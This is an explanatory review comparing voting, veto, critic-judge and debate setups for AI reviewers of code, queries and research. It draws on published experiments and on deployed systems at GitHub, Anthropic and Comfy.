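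In 9.7% of cases, a reviewer's run failed to produce a usable label, for instance because the reviewer garbled the comment it was judging. The majority rule counted approvals, so a missing label worked like an objection, whereas under the veto rule, which counted objections, it worked like an approval. Repairing the labels greatly improved the majority rule's estimates but barely changed the veto's. In a review, it is sensible to repeat a failed run.

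A buyer can also use labelled examples to correct the overall approval rate. Suppose a reviewer approves 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, and it approves 94.4% of a new model's comments. If g is the true share of valid comments, then 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g) = 0.944, which gives g = 92.4%. Jain and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version to all 14 reviewers at once. Using human labels for five models, they estimated the sixth model's share of valid comments to within 1.2 percentage points on average. This method estimates how many of a model's comments are wrong, but doesn't identify which ones.

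### Acceptance only if everyone agrees

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the strictest veto, which requires unanimous approval. Fifteen open-weight models turned 82 plain-language questions about an online shop into database queries. The six best models then reviewed the 492 queries they had written. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases.

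Ullah and Serwadda tried all 63 panels that six reviewers can form. Each added reviewer can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the panel accepts fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Adding a reviewer improves the panel only if wrong acceptances fall faster than correct ones.

The best single reviewers accepted right queries at a rate just under 40 percentage points higher than wrong ones. Some reviewers approved almost every right query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three did slightly better, accepting nearly all the right queries and just under 60% of the wrong ones. Almost all panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but these larger panels also rejected many more right ones.

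Independent reviewers would have gained much more. Suppose each accepts 95% of correct queries and 55% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. Three independent reviewers would all accept 86% of the correct queries and 17% of the wrong ones, a gap of 69 points. The small gain in the experiment suggests that the reviewers approved many of the same wrong queries.

The choice of reviewers mattered as well as their number. Panels that included OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were often among the best of their size, and panels that included models weaker at programming were often near the bottom. CodeLlama, the weakest of the six at writing queries, couldn't distinguish its own right queries from its wrong ones, while the larger gpt-oss model separated right from wrong queries by more than 80 points.

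Five of the six models answered almost every question correctly, so there were few wrong queries and the rates for them are uncertain. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test a majority vote or a rule that needs two objections, so the experiment doesn't show that unanimity is the best rule. Unanimity makes most sense if a person checks everything the panel rejects, and if that check takes little effort compared with the harm from a wrong query. A unanimous panel can also stop at the first objection, which saves calls on bad work but not on good work.

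### A critic for a weaker judge

Votes and vetoes count objections without weighing them, whereas in the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, a judge weighs them. They wanted to know whether a weaker model can grade a stronger model's answers accurately enough to help train it, so the judge was always weaker than the model that played both proposer and critic.

The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. The judge saw each answer in four ways: alone, with the proposer's defence of it (called consultancy), with the critic's opening verdict and reasons, and with a full two-round debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added olympiad-level math problems in a forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*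 (2026). The table gives the judge's macro-F1 out of 100.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer alone | With defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
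| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings. In the other two, both on code, it made no measurable difference, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points.

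The critic corrected the judge's bias in either direction. On code, the larger Qwen judge accepted too many wrong answers, and the critic's opening cut the share of wrong answers it accepted by 35 percentage points while barely changing the share of right answers it accepted. On the puzzles, Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers, and the critic's opening raised the share it accepted by 33 percentage points. A critic must be free to agree with an answer to correct both biases, because one that must always attack could only push the judge towards rejection.

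With the larger Qwen pair, about half of debate's lead over consultancy on code depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. In some debates, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that the answer was right, but the judge overruled them with a counterexample it had made up, often after a mistake in arithmetic. When Elasky and colleagues removed the instructions that encouraged suspicion, consultancy improved by eight points and debate hardly changed, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

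Consultancy is also a weak baseline for choosing a review method, because a judge who hears only from the proposer tends to agree with it. On math, debate with the gpt-oss pair beat consultancy by 6.4 points but scored no higher than the same judge reading the answer alone. Full debate clearly beat this answer-only baseline in four of the eight pairings.

### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped on code and logic only if it was better at judging answers than the unaided judge and the judge checked its claims.

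Comparing the critic with the judge working alone predicted whether adding the critic would help. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge (the gpt-oss pair on code) or less than a point better (the smaller Qwen pair). Whether the model was better at checking answers than at producing them did not predict the result, since this was true in all five pairings.

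To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers examined samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the three successful pairings did so at least 91% of the time when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the results can't show whether meeting just one condition would be enough.

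Even where debate worked, a judge with a critic scored within three points of the critic itself. Someone already running the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. The judge matters more when it stands in for a person who must make the final decision, which was closer to the researchers' purpose.

Using a stronger judge removed most of the gain from debate. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge of the code answers, the score for judging the answer alone rose from 66.1 to 80.1. The score after a full debate was 83.7, almost the same as with the weaker judge, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A buyer who can afford the stronger model gets most of the benefit by having it review the answer once.

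### What the rebuttals added

In the three successful pairings on code and logic, the verdict after the full debate matched the verdict after the critic's opening 94% to 99% of the time, and the scores did not measurably differ. Once the answer exists, a verdict takes two calls with the opening alone and six with the full debate. On math, the smallest judge scored five points lower with the full debate than with the opening alone.

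The critic writes its opening before any exchange begins, so the opening is in effect one independent review. The best result for debate in this experiment therefore also supports independent review with a judge that checks the reviewer's claims.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate won only because it used more compute. They added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution to the programming problem without seeing the first consultant's, and the judge ruled on both solutions. With two consultants instead of one, the larger Qwen judge scored 2.1 points higher, which could be chance, and the smaller one scored 5.6 points lower.

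This control gives the judge a second advocate, but nobody looks for errors in either solution. Comparing debate with independent review would require giving the same solution to several critics that can't see one another's reports, then combining their verdicts by a vote or a veto. The researchers didn't do this, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second critic would be more useful than a rebuttal.

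### When the critic is wrong

The forum post gives the judge's recall on three pairings, depending on whether the critic had judged the answer correctly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

The drop is partly due to difficulty, because critics make mistakes on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway. But Elasky and colleagues think much of debate's success comes from the critic's better judgement, with the judge mostly "rubber stamping" it. The larger Qwen judge worked through the problem itself in almost all of the correct code verdicts the researchers examined, yet it did worst when the critic was wrong, so checking a claim evidently doesn't guarantee noticing that it is false. The critic and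 judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors. A commenter on the post suggested testing mixed families.

Another commenter objected that macro-F1 might overstate debate's advantage because it gives a higher score to a judge that splits its verdicts more evenly. The researchers then published plain accuracy, and debate still beat consultancy by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings on code and logic. The same commenter said that letting the critic agree makes the method "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. This objection matters for the theory of debate, whose guarantees assume opposing players, but much less to someone who only wants correct verdicts.

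### Debate with a vote at the end

The largest improvement in verdicts comes from a side study by Cheng, Liu and colleagues in *VeRA* (2026), a project that generates new math problems from old ones. They wanted a reliable way to check answers and tested one on 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems, each with one right answer and two or three wrong ones.

The baseline was a single review by GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. In the debate, five copies of the same model had different jobs, such as checking whether a theorem applied, solving the problem independently or testing boundary cases. Each had to consider the strongest argument against its own view and label the answer supported, refuted or not yet settled. In later rounds, each copy received the vote count and the open disagreements, replied to an opposing claim and carried out a new check. The panel accepted an answer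 if at least three copies labeled it supported. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | One reviewer | Five reviewers in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with every answer judged correctly, out of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Calls per answer | 1 | 10 to 25 |

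The debate reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold alone can't do. But debate used up to 25 times as many calls as the method it was compared with, and Cheng and colleagues credit the result to both the exchange and the larger budget. They didn't test a plain vote among five reviewers.

The single reviewer accepted 52% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones. If five reviewers had those rates and erred independently, a three-vote rule would accept about 6 of the 137 wrong answers and 31 or 32 of the 58 right ones, so about 84% of the accepted answers would be right. By this rough calculation, voting could account for most of the drop in wrong acceptances, but it wouldn't explain why the debate accepted 37 right answers. Copies of one model also share errors, so a real vote would probably accept more wrong answers than this.

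The extra right answers may have come from the discussion, the repeated checks or the more detailed instructions. Testing a single reviewer with those instructions would help separate these explanations, as would testing five that never see each other's reports.

### Panels that vote and panels that discuss

Two studies compare single reviewers, votes and round-table debates on larger sets of verdicts. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small open-weight models, with up to 14 billion parameters, judge answers to questions in math, science and general reasoning. The models also saw the reference answer, so much of their task was comparing two answers.

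The best single model, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best models. The best panel reached 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 points using three times as many calls. The worst panel scored below Phi-4 alone. The top models shared most of their mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

In the debates, three reviewers gave independent verdicts and then criticised one another's for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Every debating team scored below its strongest member. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, against 87.81% for one copy, and the best mixed team scored 3.29 points below its best member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict gives reviewers little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a reviewer that was right. The voting panels and the debating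 teams had different members, so the study doesn't directly compare the two methods.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, compared a single majority vote among seven copies of a model with a debate of up to ten rounds among the same seven. They used six benchmarks, some of which require the reviewer to pick the better of two responses. Testing three or four models on each benchmark gave 22 comparisons.

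Debate scored higher in 15 of the 22 comparisons, voting in six, and one was a tie. Debate's average lead was only 0.3 points, because its losses were larger than its wins. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% by voting, 78.7% with a single copy and 74.0% by debating. Under the assumptions of Hu and colleagues' theory, debate should beat voting, but those assumptions evidently fail for some models and tasks.

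The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with debate, which beat the vote on all six benchmarks by an average of 2.1 points. Each difference is small compared with its margin of error, but gains on all six are harder to attribute to chance. The largest gain, from 77.8% to 81.8%, was on LLMBar, where the reviewer picks the response that follows an instruction better. Debate had a much larger budget, with several times as many calls as the vote. But more votes from the same model might not have closed the gap, since seven votes improved on a single Gemini answer by only 1.4 points on average.

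Hu and colleagues tried to save compute by stopping a debate once its results settled. Debates stopped after two to eight rounds, and accuracy fell by at most about one point. Their method tracks how many of the seven reviewers are right, so it needs an answer key. A buyer could use it on labelled examples to choose a fixed number of rounds, but not to decide when to stop on new work.

After about two rounds of discussion, the seven copies were usually all correct or all wrong. Unanimity after a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than unanimity among reviewers who have not talked. If reviewers discuss before they can veto, there will seldom be a dissenter left to use the veto.

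The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Laddha and colleagues gave their reviewers the right answer, which left little to debate. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a reviewer could notice something in a response that the others had overlooked. Neither study used the same number of calls for votes and debates.

### People and models as judges

A critic's argument may help a person more than a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each, in three short turns. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In the human experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy session.

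People judging alone were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. When they heard from only one advocate, their accuracy didn't improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Both AI models were right far more often before reading any arguments than the people were afterwards, so these figures don't mean that people make better judges. The people started below the 50% they would get by guessing, since Carro and colleagues chose topics that few non-experts know. A judge that already gets most answers right has less to gain from an argument and more to lose from a persuasive false one. The debaters also had to defend the side they were given, so one always argued for a falsehood, unlike the critic that could agree with a right answer.

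Carro and colleagues also combined judges into panels of three to seven. For human judges, a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. For AI judges, no voting or other combination rule improved accuracy significantly, even with more judges.

When similar AI judges discussed a case, a lone judge or minority that was right abandoned its answer more often than a minority that was wrong adopted the correct one. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. For a panel of copies, collecting the verdicts before any discussion and recording who objected is therefore safer.

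## Field trials and records of working review systems

Most of the experiments so far had an answer key. People who use AI review in their daily work don't have one, so they judge it by other signs, such as whether an author finds a report useful or how often a team has to undo a change.

### Authors rank reports on their own papers

In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) generated three AI reports on each of 44 economics meta-analyses (papers that combine the results of many earlier studies). They asked each paper's authors to rank the reports by how useful they would be for improving the paper. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, debate systems that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. They registered their plan in advance and hid which system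 had written which report.

The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If there were no ties, these gaps would give the single pass an average rank of about 1.6 and both debate systems an average rank near 2.2, compared with 2 for random ranking. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

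Usefulness to an author is different from recall. An author may find one suggestion that changes the whole analysis more useful than a list of nine small errors, even if the list covers more of the paper's defects. Authors may also mark down a criticism that is true but unwelcome. The trial doesn't measure verdict accuracy either, since nobody had to decide whether a paper was good enough to publish.

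All the reports had the same length and template, so no system could win just by writing more. But this also left no room to list any extra problems the debates found. The trial therefore tests whether systems that debate choose and explain their points better, but gives little evidence about whether they find more problems.

AI judges would have given a different answer from the authors. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, would have put paper-workshop first. Authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually placed it first and never last, while three AI judges almost always placed the real referee report last. This is a reason to be careful with results that rest entirely on AI judges, such as the gains from revising criticisms in EquiReview-R.

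The trial did not test a group of independent reviewers. The debate systems used enough tokens for about thirty single passes. Comparing them with a merged report from even five such passes, cut to the same length, would have been more informative.

### Agents told to disprove each finding

False findings do the most harm when a stranger has to read them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a 31-day search for defects that aimed to avoid this. The seven targets included security libraries, compilers and the written standard for the C++ programming language. In its final form, the procedure had five steps:

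1. Several agents search separate parts of the target, each with different background material. They must say why each candidate might not be a real flaw.
2. One agent argues that the candidate is real, and two others try to disprove it. The two attackers see the claim but not the argument for it. One refutation based on the code is enough to reject the candidate.
3. Survivors go through a larger round, with two agents in favour and three against.
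4. An agent tests the candidate in practice, for instance by running the code.
5. A critic from another model family gets a short summary and makes its own assessment.

The agents have opposing jobs, but they work at the same time in separate contexts and never reply to one another. A coordinating agent then compares what they wrote. So the system is closer to independent review with assigned sides than to a critic-defender exchange.

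Rejecting candidates early also saves compute. The first two rounds use eight agents per candidate, but the first round rejected about 63% of candidates, so the average candidate would need only about five.

Over the whole campaign, the procedure rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. On the two projects where Agarwal applied the finished procedure, it rejected 25 of 30, or 83%. The critic from the other family removed only about five candidates, but all of them had survived the earlier checks. On one project, that critic also found three bugs that the first family had missed and mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes.

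Four findings received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and maintainers merged eight other security-related fixes. This acceptance by outsiders is better evidence that the filter is accurate than its high rejection rate, because a filter that rejected candidates at random could have the same rate.

The worst failure came early, in a search of the encryption library OpenSSL with more than 80 agents. Agarwal writes that all of them endorsed a flaw that would have let an attacker learn secrets from how the library responded to altered messages. Only ten had the job of checking it, and all ten confirmed it, including one from a stronger model tier. A fresh run of the model then compiled the library and tested for the flaw. Two cases that would have produced different responses if the flaw were real produced the same one, so the flaw didn't exist.

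Every agent had made the same wrong assumption about how the library handles a certain kind of message. Because their errors were correlated, eighty votes provided no more evidence than one, and less than a single test. Agarwal then made testing mandatory. In another project, though, a test confirmed a false finding because the test program detected its own calculation instead of a leak from the library.

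The filter also rejected at least one real flaw. In a library for colour management, the agents unanimously judged that nobody could exploit a bug, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for other ways to trigger it, found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes, and the bug received a CVE identifier. The finding survived only because a person overrode the vote. Agarwal didn't measure recall, so nobody knows how many other rejected candidates were real.

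Agarwal is open about the confounds:

- The procedure changed during the campaign, so the early discoveries can't be credited to its final form.
- One person with expertise in the field chose the targets, improved the prompts and sometimes overruled the agents.
- The targets differed. About 15 agents found two CVE-listed flaws in one library, while more than 80 found none in Chrome.
- Agarwal didn't remove any stage to see what it contributed.

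The figures for individual stages are also rough, because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards. The second round reportedly rejected 42% of the survivors of the first. Together, the two rounds would leave about 37 of the 171 candidates, which is almost the final number, so the later stages would have had hardly any to reject. Skipping the arguments and testing every candidate directly might cost more, since some tests needed a rented server, but the campaign included no comparison.

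### GitHub's three tiers

GitHub added a third tier, Max, to its review service in December 2026. In *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, 송 (2026) names the models in the two cheaper tiers. Pogorelec gives GitHub's test results.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Four copies of GPT-5.6 Luna | Three copies of GPT-6.1 Sol | Eight, across three models |
| Filter | Vote | GPT-6 Astra checks and merges | Another reviewer checks and merges |
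| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Comments per review | Just over one | Just over one | About two |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

The first two rows are design choices, and the rest are measurements or estimates. Moving from Lite to Balanced raises the share of issues caught by four points for an extra $0.99, and moving from Balanced to Max raises it by six more for an extra $6.72. Each point costs about four and a half times as much in the second step. GitHub intends Lite for checks during development and Max for a final check before a change is merged, after which a missed bug becomes expensive.

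Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%. This comparison can't show whether a checking reviewer does better than a vote, because Lite and Balanced also differ in model and number of reviewers. GitHub also tested the tiers on different work, trying Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million changes, some from outside the company, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

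GitHub explains its preference for a checker with an example in which three reviewers make three findings between them. All three notice that the code passes a time in seconds to a cache that takes milliseconds. Two notice that the cache keeps old data after a product's name changes. One gives a false warning about a missing product. If one vote is enough to keep a finding, precision is 67% and recall is 100%. If two votes are required, both are 100%, and if three are required, recall falls to 50%. Two is the right threshold here, but 송 reports GitHub's view that the right number varies from change to change, while a checker that opens the other files can keep both bugs and drop the false warning without a threshold. GitHub says its own experiments also favoured the checker.

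The most useful result for someone with a fixed budget comes from a comparison on ReviewBench, a set of 219 changes from open-source projects. Unlike most comparisons of review systems, it held spending equal. At $3 per review, the best setup with a single model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and the best setup that could mix GPT-6.1 Sol with Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%.

The 4.9-point gap may overstate the benefit of mixing models, though. GitHub counted single-model setups among the mixed ones, so the best mixed score could not be lower than the best single-model score. If GitHub picked the best setup in each group by its score on the same 219 changes, the mixed group was also more likely to score high by chance because it had more setups. Yang and colleagues found no benefit from using three different models instead of three copies of one model. Neither experiment included a debate.

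*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) calls its list of real issues "multi-source ground truth", but the list leaves out any issue that every source missed.

GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) also introduces an Adaptive setting that matches the depth of the review to the change, giving routine changes a quick pass. This may affect a team's total bill more than the choice between a vote and a checker, because most teams have many routine changes.

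### Anthropic's hunters and voters

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process for code written mostly by Claude. Before a change is up for review, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate pass checks for security problems. A classifier sets the number of human approvals required, from zero to two, based on the change's risk.

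An open finding from either review blocks the change. The process therefore uses a vote for findings and a veto for the verdict.

According to Anthropic's documentation, each hunter in the version that Anthropic sells looks for a different class of issue, and a later step checks the candidates against how the code behaves. Sabaliauskaite's inspection teams divided the work in a similar way. Their members' findings overlapped less, but each member also found less.

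Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once the system was in use. The system therefore comments more often than people did, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the defects it finds. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, reports that a review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true share of false findings may be higher, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it as incorrect. The 1% figure also can't be compared with GitHub's 75%, which counts comments that pointed to real issues.

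According to the October figures, the number of changes that the Claude Code team merged more than doubled from June to September, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total.

The reverted share is a useful warning signal, and Wang presents it as one. The team aims to save people's time without increasing reverts or incidents. The share is an imperfect measure of review because the team can switch off a faulty feature or repair it with a new change, and neither counts as a revert. Tests, staged releases and better code from newer models could also have lowered the share, so the hunters and voters may not account for all of the drop.

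Without a limit, review can also use up a whole budget. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

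Paddo, a programmer who writes about AI coding tools, objects that every hunter and voter at Anthropic is Claude, so they may all miss the same bug. Paddo has a model from another company review changes after Claude does. Over five weeks, the second model did 51 such reviews. In 45 of them it found at least one bug that Claude accepted after checking, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

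These numbers are less impressive than they look. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Claude was also running at medium effort, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". There was also no control in which Claude reviewed the code a second time. In many of the experiments on repeated review, the same model found new defects on a second reading, so using a different model may explain only part of the result.

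### Comfy's eight reviews and one judge

Comfy, the company behind the image-generation program ComfyUI, has a smaller system, described in *How we got four rival AI labs to fight*. It sends a code change to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. Each model reviews the change twice, first on the assumption that the code is broken, to find where, and then on the assumption that the normal case works, to find an input that fails.

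The eight reviews go to one judge, a Claude Opus model, which is told not to trust them. The reviewers are meant to report too much, leaving the judge to discard most of it. The judge reads the whole changed files, while the reviewers see only the changed lines. It sorts the findings into verified problems, problems that predate the change, and false alarms, then publishes at most ten.

On a change that let users edit images, only Claude flagged that the code allowed several images where one provider's model accepts just one, and only OpenAI's model flagged that the code dropped a content-moderation setting. A rule requiring two votes would have discarded both findings. On another change, which two people had already approved, four of the eight reviews flagged a line that could silently reverse the order of a list if someone misspelled a setting. The two-vote rule would have kept that finding.

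The system runs only when someone asks for it, because people would learn to ignore the comments if a one-line change got eight hostile reviews. To protect the budget, it refuses changes of more than 5,000 lines and doesn't review the same code twice. The prompts are stored where the change under review can't alter them, so a malicious programmer can't rewrite the judge's instructions.

Comfy pays a flat $200 a month and had used the system on about 110 changes by the time of the post. Its engineer says that "none of this is benchmarked". If a change has 14 real problems, the limit of ten leaves out four. The judge may also favour findings from the other Claude model. The engineer argues that models from four companies find more problems than four runs of one model would, but hasn't tested this and would like to.

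### Missed defects and other uses of the money

All three companies learn mainly from the comments their systems make. GitHub (2026), for instance, lets programmers close a comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". Suppose they close 90 comments as addressed and 10 as incorrect. Assuming each addressed comment fixed a different defect, recall was 90% if the code had 100 real defects and 10% if it had 900. The labels would be the same in both cases because programmers label only the system's comments, which don't cover the defects it missed.

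According to paddo, Anthropic's team turns each past incident into a test case and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise the score on these cases. The cases don't depend on what the reviewers noticed, so they can include defects the reviewers missed. But they cover only defects that caused visible trouble, and an unnoticed error in a rarely used function may never become a test case.

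The records contain even less information about alternatives. One Max review costs as much as six or seven Balanced reviews or about forty Lite ones, and GitHub's published results don't show what those would catch together. Forty Lite reviews would mostly repeat one another, since the benefit of running the same reviewer again shrinks after the third run, according to 송. Six Balanced reviews are a more plausible alternative. Even the total cost of Agarwal's campaign is uncertain, because the figure of about $250 covers subscription fees but not the labour of the person who ran it.

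Compute may also be a smaller expense than the time spent checking results. Pogorelec describes a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, in which the automated analysis took about 10 hours and checking its 312 candidates took about 80 more. The researchers confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, which works out to about 48 minutes of checking per confirmed vulnerability. When checking takes so much longer than the analysis, a filter that removes false candidates could be worth using even if it finds nothing new, provided that it doesn't also remove many of the real vulnerabilities.
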